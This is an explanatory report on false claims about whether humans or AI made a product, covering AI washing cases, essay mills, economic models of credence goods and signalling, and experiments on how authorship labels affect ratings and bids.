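# False claims about whether humans or AI made something: the markets, the evidence and the remedies

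## The two kinds of false claim and the markets where they are made

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and marketed its shopping app as artificial intelligence that could complete a purchase on any retail website with one tap. Call-centre workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, according to fraud charges that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in April 2025 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). In Nairobi, a large trade grew up in writing essays that students overseas handed in as their own. Most of the jobs left in that trade consist of editing AI text so that it passes as human, The Next Web reported in *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*.

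An origin claim is a seller's statement about whether a person or an AI system made a product or performed a service. It can be false in either direction. AI washing means false or exaggerated claims that a product or company uses AI, including human labour presented as automation. A false human claim presents AI output as a person's work. Buyers often cannot tell, because a parcel can arrive and an essay can read well whether a person or an AI did the work. Economists call a product or service a credence good if it has a quality that buyers cannot check even after using it.

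"AI washing" takes its name from greenwashing, the practice of overstating how kind a product is to the environment. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, drew that comparison in a first public warning in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Washing Erodes Consumer and Investor Trust, Raises Legal Risk* (2024). The typology in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) includes an old rules-based workflow rebranded as "AI-powered", a service with people in the loop advertised as fully autonomous, and undisclosed manual review of outputs. Only the last two involve hidden human labour. In the rebranded workflow, a machine does the work, but the technology is less advanced than the customer was led to expect.

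A capability claim is a seller's statement about what an AI product can do, whoever or whatever does the work. The US Federal Trade Commission brought such a case in August 2025 against Air AI, a seller of business coaching and support services. According to DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025), the agency alleged that the company deceptively marketed its AI tool as able to run autonomously and let buyers replace staff or avoid hiring. A claim like this is false if the tool can't do what the seller says, even if no humans are secretly doing its work. Some statements are both kinds of claim, such as Nate's pitch to investors that it could transact "without human intervention". A customer can test a capability claim by running the product, at least if no one is secretly helping it, whereas an origin claim is about what happens at the seller's end.

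The name for the opposite lie is less settled. GZERO Media's *What is "human-washing"?* credits the AI researcher Emily Dardaman with using "human-washing" for AI that pretends to be human. Dardaman had seen a start-up declare "We're not AIs" in an advertisement that used a deepfake of its chief executive. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, use the older term for both lies, which they call "deceptive boasting" and "deceptive denial", though they concede that current usage covers only exaggeration. Their scheme sets the problem out clearly by classifying companies by both what they say about AI and what they do. But using one term for two opposite lies invites confusion, especially since "AI washing" already has several meanings.

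One of those meanings, in use since early 2026, is blaming AI for layoffs that a company would have made anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the phrase that way in February, Fortune reported, and *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) describes the same accusation against the Australian airline Qantas over 850 job cuts. The dispute in these cases is about an employer's reason for cutting jobs, not a seller's account of how something was made.

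### Who is deceived

AI washing mostly deceives people who invest in a company or buy on behalf of one. An investor who hears that software does the work expects the firm to handle ten times the orders without ten times the staff, and will value it accordingly. A firm that secretly relies on a call centre cannot grow like that. Investors put more than $40 million into Nate for its supposed automation, while its shoppers presumably got their sneakers either way. A business that buys a tool to save on wages also needs the automation to be real, and it may have promised its own clients that no stranger would read their files.

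Essay selling has a longer chain, from the ghostwriter to the student to the university. The trade is a form of contract cheating, in which a student submits work for credit that someone else produced, usually for payment. Businesses that sell such work are called essay mills. A student in London or New York who pays for an essay online will probably get one written in Kenya, according to the BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat*, which describes the trade in its booming years. Under that arrangement, the student knowingly paid for a human ghostwriter and got one, and only the university was fooled.

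AI also lets essay sellers deceive the students who buy from them. A student who pays for human writing may now get a machine draft with a few words changed, and the university then receives a paper that the student did not write and that perhaps no human wrote. Other customers knowingly pay for humanising, which means editing AI text, by hand or with software, so that it passes as human writing. They want to deceive the university and get past its AI detector, the software that estimates whether a text came from a machine.

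Readers, listeners and shoppers buy finished works such as books, songs and prints. Rogelberg (2026) reported in August, in *'Buyers aren't yet opening their wallets'*, that AI-generated assets were flooding online marketplaces while consumers snubbed them for human-made products. Sellers therefore have a motive not to disclose AI use. It is harder to say whether silence amounts to a false claim. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla count "not stating" AI use as deceptive denial, which is a very broad definition, since a seller who says nothing about origin has made no statement that could be false. But most readers infer from an author's name and photograph on a book jacket that a person wrote the book, even if the jacket doesn't mention AI. The answer therefore depends a good deal on what buyers assume when they are told nothing, and those assumptions are changing.

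Researchers who pay for human answers are an odd case, because they care about little except whether a human gave the answer. A psychologist who runs a survey has no use for a chatbot's reply, however fluent and thoughtful. The sellers are usually individual workers who earn small sums per task, and when they pass off a chatbot's answers as their own, they spoil the data for everyone who later relies on the study.

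### The range between human and AI

A lot of real work doesn't fit neatly into either "human" or "AI". A writer may use AI to check spelling, look things up, suggest an outline or produce passages of a draft, or may start from a complete machine draft and edit it. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of how students write professional messages, found that they gave the software five roles: corrector, polisher, composer, advisor and deliberator. The corrector fixes grammar, while the deliberator works out what to say and writes the message. According to the study, at some point between these two roles the student stops being an author whose text the software reviews and becomes the reviewer of a text the software wrote, though the study does not specify exactly where.

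One response is to number the steps. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) grades each segment of a text by how it came into existence:

- G0: a person wrote it without generative AI.
- G1: AI helped to complete it.
- G2: AI generated it from a simple prompt.
- G3: AI generated it from a detailed prompt.
- G4: AI generated it over a back-and-forth conversation.
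- G5: AI generated it through a structured process of several steps.

This scale is far more informative than a yes or no, but a higher number does not mean a person contributed less. Someone who spends a week designing a G5 process may put more thought into the result than someone at G2 who types one line and accepts the output.

The texts themselves do not fall on a single scale from human-written to AI-generated either. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) measured 14 features of style, such as punctuation, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary, in 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts and another 273,420 that AI had edited. Editing did not move texts part of the way towards the generated ones, as it should have if it were just a small dose of generation. Its largest effect was on lexical density, roughly the share of words that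 carry content, a feature that did little to distinguish human-written from generated text.

Anyone who wants a verdict therefore has to pick a cut-off. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI ideas in long texts, shows how this works with the commercial detector Pangram 4, which estimates what fractions of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human. The paper counts a text as AI when

AI-written fraction + ½ × AI-assisted fraction ≥ 0.5

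Under this rule, an entirely AI-assisted text scores exactly 0.5 and counts as AI. If a tenth of the text is unassisted, the score falls to 0.45 and the text counts as human. Some rule is necessary, and this one is reasonable, but a different weight for assisted text would reverse the verdict on many documents.

The same goes for a seller's label. Suppose a novelist types every sentence of a book but takes the plot from a chatbot, and the publisher prints "human-made" on the cover. The label is true if it means that no AI system generated any of the sentences, but false if it means that the novelist used no AI at any stage. The publisher has not said which meaning applies, so no fact about how the novelist worked could make the label true or false. A usable threshold must specify how much AI is allowed and whether that is measured in words or ideas. The University of Kent's *AI-generated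 content, trust and authorship* raises this last point about watermarks, signals hidden in AI output for matching software to find, by asking whether one reveals enough about the ideas and judgement behind a work.

Claims to have used AI are just as vague. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla give the example of Coca-Cola, which said in 2023 that it had "co-created" a drink with AI without really explaining what the AI had done. It is hard to imagine what evidence would refute such a claim.

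Some claims are still false by any threshold a reasonable buyer might have in mind, such as a seller's claim that a human expert wrote an essay when a machine wrote all of it. Nate set its own threshold by telling investors that its app was fully automated except in certain "edge cases", but prosecutors put the real automation rate at effectively zero. Claims are harder to judge when humans and machines each did part of the work, as is now true of a lot of ordinary work.

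### From the chess machine to ChatGPT

For most of the history of these claims, the hidden worker was a person. The Mechanical Turk of 1770 was a supposed chess-playing machine with a chess master hidden inside. Amazon borrowed the name in 2005 for an online marketplace where businesses paid people a few cents per task to label data, transcribe recordings or answer surveys. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

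That headline is a little unfair, because Bezos's joke reveals that people did the tasks, and the businesses that posted them on Mechanical Turk knew this. But the marketplace provided human labour on demand, at any hour and with no minimum order, and a business that bought the answers could pass them on to its own customers as the output of software. Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the work as a full-time job after a serious illness, describes it as typically underpaid.

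By the late 2010s a company could gain a good deal just by calling itself an AI company. Kelnar and Kostadinov (2019) individually reviewed 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in 13 European countries for *The State of AI 2019*, a report for the investment firm MMC Ventures. They found evidence of AI that was material to the company's value proposition in 1,580 of them, or 56 per cent, which the report rounds up to "approximately 60%". Barclays, the bank that partnered on the report, presented the remainder in its press release, *New research from MMC Ventures identifies 'the age of the AI entrepreneur'* (2019), as 40 per cent of "AI" companies that "demonstrate little evidence of AI".

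The survey shows that the AI label was a poor guide to a company's product at a time when companies with the label raised more money. It does not show how many companies lied. HEC Paris points out that in many cases third-party analytics sites had applied the label, and the companies were not advertising themselves as AI firms. A firm that used AI only in a minor part of its business would also have failed the test, and the survey did not look for hidden human workers. According to HEC Paris, companies labelled as AI start-ups attracted 15 to 50 per cent more funding than other technology firms. The label may not explain all of that gap, since Kelnar and Kostadinov attribute the larger sums that AI companies raise to the technology itself and to a plentiful supply of capital.

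After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, machines became cheaper than people for many kinds of writing. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by researchers in Switzerland that between 33 and 46 per cent of workers on a paid Mechanical Turk summarising task had used language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The estimate covers only one task, which suits language models unusually well, so it is weak evidence about the platform as a whole. Still, some buyers who were paying for human work were now getting machine output.

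Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers in July 2026, and the service "permanently closed on September 30, 2026", according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). There is little evidence that AI caused the closure. Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment". Krista Pawloski, a data worker who organises others on the platform, said it had been declining for years as rivals arrived and Amazon put less into it. Demand for human-labelled data has meanwhile grown, and newer firms such as Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit the workers.

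The reversal has also come at different times for different jobs. Transcription work in Kenya began to decline in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, The Next Web reports. In other jobs the reversal has barely begun. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, run an index that measures how much online freelance work the leading models can complete, in fields such as product design and data analysis. The best model completed 2.5 per cent of the tasks in October 2025 and 16 per cent in July 2026. As the models quickly improve, it becomes possible to pass off AI work as human in more trades each year. But they still can't complete most of the tasks in the index, so a company that has promised customers automation of such work still has a reason to hire people and hide them.

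## Economic theory: when lying about origin pays

Shoppers can judge a shirt before they buy it and a wine once they have drunk it. Economists call the shirt a search good and the wine an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a third category, credence goods, such as repair work. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part on the bill, or even whether the mechanic fitted one.

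Economists have since used the term in two ways. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, apply it to goods where customers do not know what they need. The seller makes the diagnosis and can then do too much work, do too little, or charge for work that was never done. But people who want a song by a human musician know what they want and can't tell whether they got it, however often they listen. That fits the second usage, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with products that differ in how they were made, such as organic food and dolphin-friendly tuna.

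The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that honest dealing can survive in repair markets, given some other conditions, if sellers are liable for repairs that fail or if customers can verify what the seller did. When Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade in a laboratory market, liability made a crucial difference and verifiability a minor one at best. For claims about origin, verifiability probably matters more than liability. A car that still won't start is evidence against the mechanic, but a machine-written novel has no equivalent failure. Verifiability is also more useful for origin than for repairs. In the experiment, sellers could still supply the wrong repair even when customers could verify the work, because customers did not know which repair they needed. A buyer who already knows they want human work only has to find out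 who made it.

### The gain from a single lie

Suppose buyers value a human-made illustration at 80 and an AI-generated one at 10. The human piece costs 50 to make and the AI piece costs 2. (These numbers are hypothetical.) If sellers can charge what buyers think a piece is worth, an honest human illustrator makes a profit of 30 per piece, an honest seller of AI pieces makes 8, and a seller of AI pieces who claims that a person drew them makes 78.

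Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats such a choice like any other economic decision. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get from using their time and resources in another way. For a seller who cares only about average profit, lying pays if

78 − *p* × *F* > 8

where *p* is the chance that someone catches and punishes the seller and *F* is the penalty. The expected penalty, *p* × *F*, must therefore exceed 70 per sale to deter the lie. If the chance is 1 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 7,000, nearly 90 times the price of the picture. Making the seller refund the 80 would be almost useless, since at those odds refunds cost a liar an average of 0.80 per sale.

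Catching people costs more than raising a fine, so in theory the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly. This works less well when sellers can't pay. For somebody who has only 2,000, a fine of 7,000 is no worse than one of 2,000, and deterring that person takes a 3.5 per cent chance of punishment. Becker also cites evidence on seven serious crimes, including burglary and car theft, that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. This may not be true of people who sell pictures online, but if it is, a 10 per cent chance of losing 700 will deter more dishonest sellers than a 1 per cent chance of losing 7,000.

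The number of sales matters too. A seller who passes off 200 AI pictures gains 14,000. If a single investigation covers the whole business and has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the penalty must exceed 1.4 million to deter the seller. If each picture has a separate 1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 87 per cent, and a penalty of about 16,200 on the business is enough. Random checks on individual works should therefore be effective against mass producers, provided that one discovery counts against everything they sold.

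Sellers can also respond to the threat of a fine by making vaguer claims. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models sellers who advise buyers, and finds that their advice becomes more biased and less precise when the authority needs stronger proof to punish them. An illustrator's shop might replace "drawn by hand" with "crafted with care", which no regulator could prove false.

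### What the lie does to honest sellers

A seller can gain 70 only while buyers believe the claim. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out what happens when buyers know that some sellers are lying but can't tell which. His example is the used-car market, where only the owner knows whether a car is a "lemon", or bad car. All cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale falls, and the price falls with it.

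The process can destroy a market. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1, which average 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to buyers. At every other price, too, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of the price to buyers. Nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

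The market for illustrations has only two grades, so it has a tipping point. Suppose 60 human pieces and 40 AI pieces are on sale, all labelled as human. The average value to a buyer is

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 10 = 52

Human illustrators still cover their costs, though their profit has dropped from 30 to 2. With 40 human pieces and 60 AI pieces, the fair price is 38. Human illustrators would lose 12 on each piece, so they leave. Only AI pieces then remain, and a buyer who understands this will pay 10. Human illustrators can survive only if they make at least four sevenths (about 57 per cent) of the pieces. In reality their costs differ, so those with the highest costs would leave first, and each departure would lower the price for the rest.

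Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out, as well as the money buyers lose. Each human illustration is worth 30 more to buyers than it costs to make, so when 40 of them disappear from the market, 1,200 of value is lost, and the liars gain none of it. The liars also lose as the price falls, because lying earns only 42 more than selling AI illustrations honestly at a price of 52, and nothing extra at a price of 10.

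This is difficult to apply to origin because people who buy AI pictures as human ones may never notice. Akerlof's buyers judge a car by the average quality of the cars on the market, which they can learn because people who buy lemons eventually find out. If picture buyers go on trusting the label, the price can stay at 80, and honest illustrators keep earning 30 while the liars earn 78. Honest illustrators then start to suffer when a newspaper reports how common the fraud is. They can also suffer from price competition, because a liar with costs of 2 can undercut any price they could survive on. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* describes fraudulent sellers of a useless insect repellent who compete until none of them makes a profit. Competition of that kind would drive human illustrators out of business long before it made lying unprofitable.

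Honest AI sellers don't solve the problem either. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, find that honest people make trade more likely only if goods are traceable enough to prevent arbitrage. Without that traceability, someone could buy a correctly labelled AI picture for 10, remove the label and resell it as human-made for 80.

### When a label can separate honest from dishonest sellers

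Human illustrators need some way to stand out. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies the same problem among job applicants, who know more about their abilities than employers do. Education can reveal ability even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as it costs able people less in effort and money. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. *y* units of education cost the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get 1.5 units, because that costs them 0.75 and raises their wages by 1. The others get none, because the same raise would cost them 1.5. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the two groups.

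A label that certifies human work needs the same property:

cost to an honest seller < price premium < cost to a dishonest seller

In the example, a picture that buyers believe is human sells for a premium of 70 over one they assume is AI. To deter a dishonest seller, the combined cost of any fees, faking the evidence and the expected penalty has to exceed 70. An honest illustrator with a finished picture would also pay up to 70 to have it recognised as human, but nobody making a profit of 30 will go on producing pictures if the label costs more than 30. In the market with 60 human pieces, where illustrators were already earning 2 without a label, a label that costs more than 28 would leave them worse off.

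Self-certification, in which sellers get a label on their word alone, fails this test because it costs both kinds of seller the same. Charging for it doesn't help, because a fee high enough to deter liars would bankrupt honest illustrators first. McCluskey (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, calls a label that a producer issues without outside monitoring "cheap talk", the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make. Food companies also use traceability programmes, third-party audits and signed affidavits, according to *Reputations, Market Structure, and the Choice of Quality Assurance Systems*. An affidavit is still the seller's own word, but a false one can carry a penalty, in which case the expected penalty, *p* × *F*, separates honest sellers from liars.

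Audits can separate honest sellers from liars if they are accurate enough. A liar's expected fine has to exceed 70, while an honest illustrator's expected fine, from being wrongly accused, has to stay below 30. Whatever the size of the fine, the audit must therefore be more than two and a third times as likely to catch a liar as to accuse an honest illustrator. If the audit is less accurate than this, any fine high enough to deter liars will also drive out honest illustrators. Audit fees make the requirement stricter.

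Records of the working process, such as sketches, drafts and version histories, are another kind of evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the common advice that drivers should ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car. Sketches serve a similar purpose, because an honest illustrator has them anyway and may spend 1 on filing them, while a liar has to fake them. The label separates honest illustrators from liars if faking sketches takes skilled work costing 75, but not if an AI system can generate a convincing set for 3. The value of these records therefore depends on the current cost of forging them, which may fall enough within a year to make them worthless as evidence.

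Forgery is also a problem when work is used to signal ability. A good essay used to show a student's ability because an able student could write one with less effort. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own, which employers can't detect. In one equilibrium, employers still identify every worker's ability from the submissions. Less able workers buy some or all of what they submit, which raises the standard the most able must reach to stand apart. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able therefore work harder than they did before. In education, where the submitted work has no market value, no worker gains from this.

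The result depends on workers being unable to sell their output elsewhere. If they can sell it elsewhere and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work. Some evidence suggests that signals have weakened in practice. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an estimate that the link between a cover letter's quality and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool became available. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead.

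### Why false AI claims follow other incentives

With the same costs, AI washing appears to lose money. A company that sells "AI" illustrations for 10 and secretly pays people 50 to draw them loses 40 on each one, so the lie makes sense only if someone other than the customer covers the loss.

Investors may fund a company that passes off human work as AI, because they pay for the profits they expect in future. Suppose the company sells 100,000 pictures a year. If AI really made them, it would earn 800,000 a year, and an investor who pays ten times annual profit would value it at 8 million. Because people make them, the company actually loses 4 million a year. By selling a quarter of it for 2 million, the founder can pay for six months of hidden labour, or longer if the workers are in a country with low wages. If the engineers automate the work in that time, the claim comes true and the investors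 may never find out that it was once false. If the engineers fail, the company collapses, as it would have without the money. The founder may sincerely expect to automate the work before anyone checks, and so think the chance of punishment is close to zero.

Passing off human work as AI is harder to keep up than passing off AI work as human, because every new order adds to the wage bill. A seller of disguised AI pictures, by contrast, makes more money the longer the lie goes on. Investors can also check much more thoroughly than ordinary buyers. Someone investing 2 million can spend 1% of it, or 20,000, on examining payrolls and server logs, while 1% of the price of an 80 picture is only 0.80. Investors don't always make these checks, as the Nate case shows.

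Tests of an AI product's claimed capabilities can miss flaws. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some low-quality AI systems score well on accuracy tests but generalise poorly. Their sellers have a strong incentive to publish the scores. An accuracy badge helps users avoid the low-quality systems that fail the test, but users can still mistake the others for good ones unless sellers must also disclose how well their systems generalise.

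### Repeat custom, reputation and organic food

Sellers often keep their promises without any label or fine because they don't want to lose repeat customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyse markets in which the threat of losing that business is the only thing that enforces a promise. They consider this assumption most realistic for qualities like the taste of a hamburger, which customers can judge for themselves. But customers can't punish a lie about origin that they never discover, so someone has to check origin claims for the threat to work.

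McCluskey calculated how much checking organic food needs. In this model, a producer caught making a false claim loses all future customers but pays no fine. Honesty pays if the chance of an accurate check on each sale is greater than

(cost saved by cheating ÷ honest profit) × (1 − δ) ÷ δ

where δ is how much the seller values a profit of 1 from the next sale, compared with a profit of 1 today. A human illustrator who secretly switches to AI saves 48 per piece and puts a profit of 30 per piece at risk. If δ is 0.9, checks have to cover about 18 per cent of sales. For a patient seller with a δ of 0.99, 1.6 per cent is enough. If δ is 0.6, perhaps because the seller plans to drop the account and open another, even checking every sale would not be enough. The formula also assumes an honest business worth protecting. Someone who can't draw has no such profit to lose.

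Organic fraud is easier to deter in one respect, because cheating saves less. A farmer who lies about pesticides still has to grow a crop, while an illustrator who secretly uses AI avoids 96 per cent of the costs. If cheating saved the illustrator 10 per piece instead of 48, the required rate of checking at a δ of 0.9 would fall from 18 per cent to under 4 per cent.

The organic market grew under fairly patchy supervision. According to McCluskey, US sales rose from $631 million in 1989 to $3 billion in 1996, when state and private programmes certified some of the food and no national standard was in force. Consumers paid average premiums of 25 to 30 per cent for organic produce. McCluskey takes these premiums as a sign that monitoring was happening, but allows that some people may buy such goods out of fashion or to avoid offending a friend. The president of a Minnesota wholesaler confessed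 in 1996 to selling ordinary beans and barley as organic, and a San Diego olive oil processor pleaded no contest to similar charges in 1998, though two cases can't show how common fraud was. *Game Theory Analysis of Third-Party Regulation in Organic Supply Chains* (2025) reviews later models, including one based on field data in which truthful labelling needs regular and random government monitoring, backed by penalties.

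The evidence on reputation is mixed. Akerlof expected brand names to help, since a customer who feels cheated can avoid the brand in future. But McCluskey cites a 1992 report that employees at the car repair centres of Sears, one of the best-known American retailers, recommended unnecessary repairs in 90 per cent of test cases. In Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market, letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect on efficiency. Among German garages, however, Rasch and Waibel (2015) found that firms with little concern for their reputation, or in financial trouble, had a stronger incentive to overcharge. Reputation probably does restrain established authors and studios, who have a lot to lose if the truth leaks. It should matter much less to someone using a new anonymous account.

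### Buyers who do not care

If buyers value human and AI pictures equally, human work earns no premium and sellers have no reason to lie. Some large markets already pay sellers roughly this way. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) points out that online platforms reward watch time, clicks and shares regardless of how someone made the work. YouTube states that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or its eligibility to earn money, and Spotify states that responsible disclosure is not a reason to rank a track lower. A creator may still hide AI use for fear that the audience will click on something else. The premium then comes from the audience's tastes and reaches the creator through the platform's payments.

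Human illustrators can still lose their market even if no one lies. If every buyer were indifferent to origin and valued both kinds of picture at 60, AI sellers would compete the price down towards 2, and illustrators with costs of 50 would have to leave. A believable label can protect them only to the extent that some buyers will pay at least 50 for a picture because a person drew it.

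## Experiments on how labels change what buyers value and pay

Falsely claiming that a person made a work earns a seller extra only if buyers pay more for work they believe a person made. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about who made it. In most of these experiments, people rated a work lower when they thought AI had made it. Two experiments that used real money found no drop in what people would pay, but neither was large enough to rule out a modest drop.

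### Pictures and music

Horton, White and Iyengar ran six experiments with 2,965 participants for *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023). In the first, 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labelled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered the average rating by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. But the drop was fairly consistent from person to person, so the effect size was medium, at d = 0.51 (the average gap divided by how much it varied between participants). The gap was widest, at 0.45 points, when people judged how expensive an image looked. More than 70 per cent of participants said they couldn't have told the two groups apart without the labels.

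People who see both labels side by side are likely to compare them. In the second experiment, each of the 415 participants saw images under only one condition, and the AI label mainly affected judgements of skill and expense. Differences in how complex or colourful the images seemed were no longer significant.

The third experiment told participants that the paintings were for sale at a private gallery, where most cost $150, and asked what they would pay. They offered less for paintings with an AI label. In the sixth, with a representative sample of 527 Americans, the AI label lowered a painting's estimated value by 62 per cent. But nobody bought anything in any of the six experiments, and some of the labels were odd. One credited a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord", but few artists who use AI would describe their own work that way.

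Bellaiche and colleagues also found in 2023 that people prefer pictures labelled as human-made. *Struggle Premium* (2026) interprets their result as a bonus for human work rather than a penalty for AI work. A seller of AI work would have to lie to get the bonus, but could avoid a penalty by not mentioning AI.

In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, Alwin de Rooij has since pooled 191 effect sizes from experiments published between 2017 and 2024. On average, knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on people's emotional response to a picture and a moderate negative effect on their judgement of its meaning, but the results varied a great deal. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the bias was weaker among younger people, and weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. Online panels may therefore overstate the bias among gallery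 visitors.

*Human creativity versus artificial intelligence*, a later experiment with 92 people, found an average impression rating of 5.12 for art attributed to humans and 4.47 for art attributed to AI. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22, but its means and standard deviations imply about 0.73, so the raw numbers are worth checking before comparing these studies.

For music, the penalty for an AI label depends on the genre. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a short review, gives most weight to experiments in which everyone hears the same recording. Listeners liked human-sounding classical excerpts less when told that AI had composed them. With electronic music, an AI label did not consistently reduce liking, perhaps because listeners already expect machines to be involved. If so, a producer of dance tracks has less to gain from hiding AI use than a composer of piano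 sonatas. These experiments measured liking, though, and listeners may still stream a track they like less.

### Stories, poems and essays

In the first results for writing, reported in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) found that disclosing AI use had no meaningful effect on how people evaluated a text. The same researchers then ran 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In these, disclosure lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Participants rated the texts for quality, creativity and enjoyment, but did not have to buy them.

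Readers rate creative writing slightly lower when they are told that AI wrote it, and this penalty is hard to remove. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the penalty did not reliably shrink when the researchers gave the software a name and a gender, praised its abilities, or replaced the human characters with aliens or robots. Readers who were told that a person had written a story with AI as a tool judged it as harshly as if AI had written it alone.

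Other experiments found a smaller penalty for partial AI use than for full automation. In the sixth experiment by Horton and colleagues, people valued a painting by an artist working with AI less than one by a human alone but more than one by AI alone. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) tested argumentative essays and creative stories, and found that ratings fell especially when AI had generated new content. This disagreement matters because if readers punish light AI use as severely as full automation, a novelist who used a chatbot to fix a few paragraphs has as much reason to hide it as someone who generated the whole book.

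*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) came closest to testing an actual lie. It used literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the 556 participants saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels. People showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of work labelled as human, while thirteen AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points. A magazine that uses AI to screen submissions might therefore reward a false claim of human authorship more than its human editors would.

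### When people spend their own money

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium*, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. The respondents did not have to pay anything, so researchers have also tested what people do when payment is real.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first half of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of them were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the others believed Brown had. To read the ending, they could bid part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of typing work. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their own bid. People do best under these rules by bidding exactly what the ending is worth to them, because a higher bid risks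 overpaying and a lower one risks missing the ending at a price they would have accepted.

The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but it lowered the average bid by only 0.2 cents, from about 18 cents. Readers who saw the label offered almost as much work, and spent almost as long reading, as those who thought Brown was the author. Afterwards, 36.6 per cent of all readers said that authorship would have changed what they paid: those who knew the story was AI would have paid more for human writing, and those who thought it was Brown's would have paid less for AI writing. Even in this 36.6 per cent, people who believed the story was Brown's did not bid significantly more than people who knew it was AI.

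The experiment is good evidence that ratings and surveys exaggerate the premium, but it doesn't show that the premium is zero. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings would therefore predict bids about 1.3 cents lower, and the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests it could have missed a premium of up to about 2.5 cents, or 14 per cent.

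In a larger experiment, *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,025 people over three studies to create a market for small computer games. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, and an AI system also designed games on its own. Buyers bid up to a dollar, under the same kind of pricing rule, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version. Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human designers' games, and buyers who did know bid 6.0 cents more. The difference between the two groups was far from significant (p = 0.79), and it made no difference whether buyers thought the human designer would receive their money. Buyers who saw the labels had noticed them, since they correctly recalled who had designed 92.8 per cent of the games.

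This is the strongest evidence against a human premium, but the estimate is again imprecise. The p-value implies that disclosure could have moved bids by as much as 7 cents in favour of the human games, nearly a fifth of the average bid for one.

The other problem is that every game involved AI. Buyers read on the label of a human game that its designer had "worked with an AI", and in the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers gave a human author who used AI no extra credit. The experiment therefore couldn't detect whether buyers would pay more for a game made without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also doubt that their results extend to music and books, where stars dominate, and say buyers might pay more if they were familiar with individual producers.

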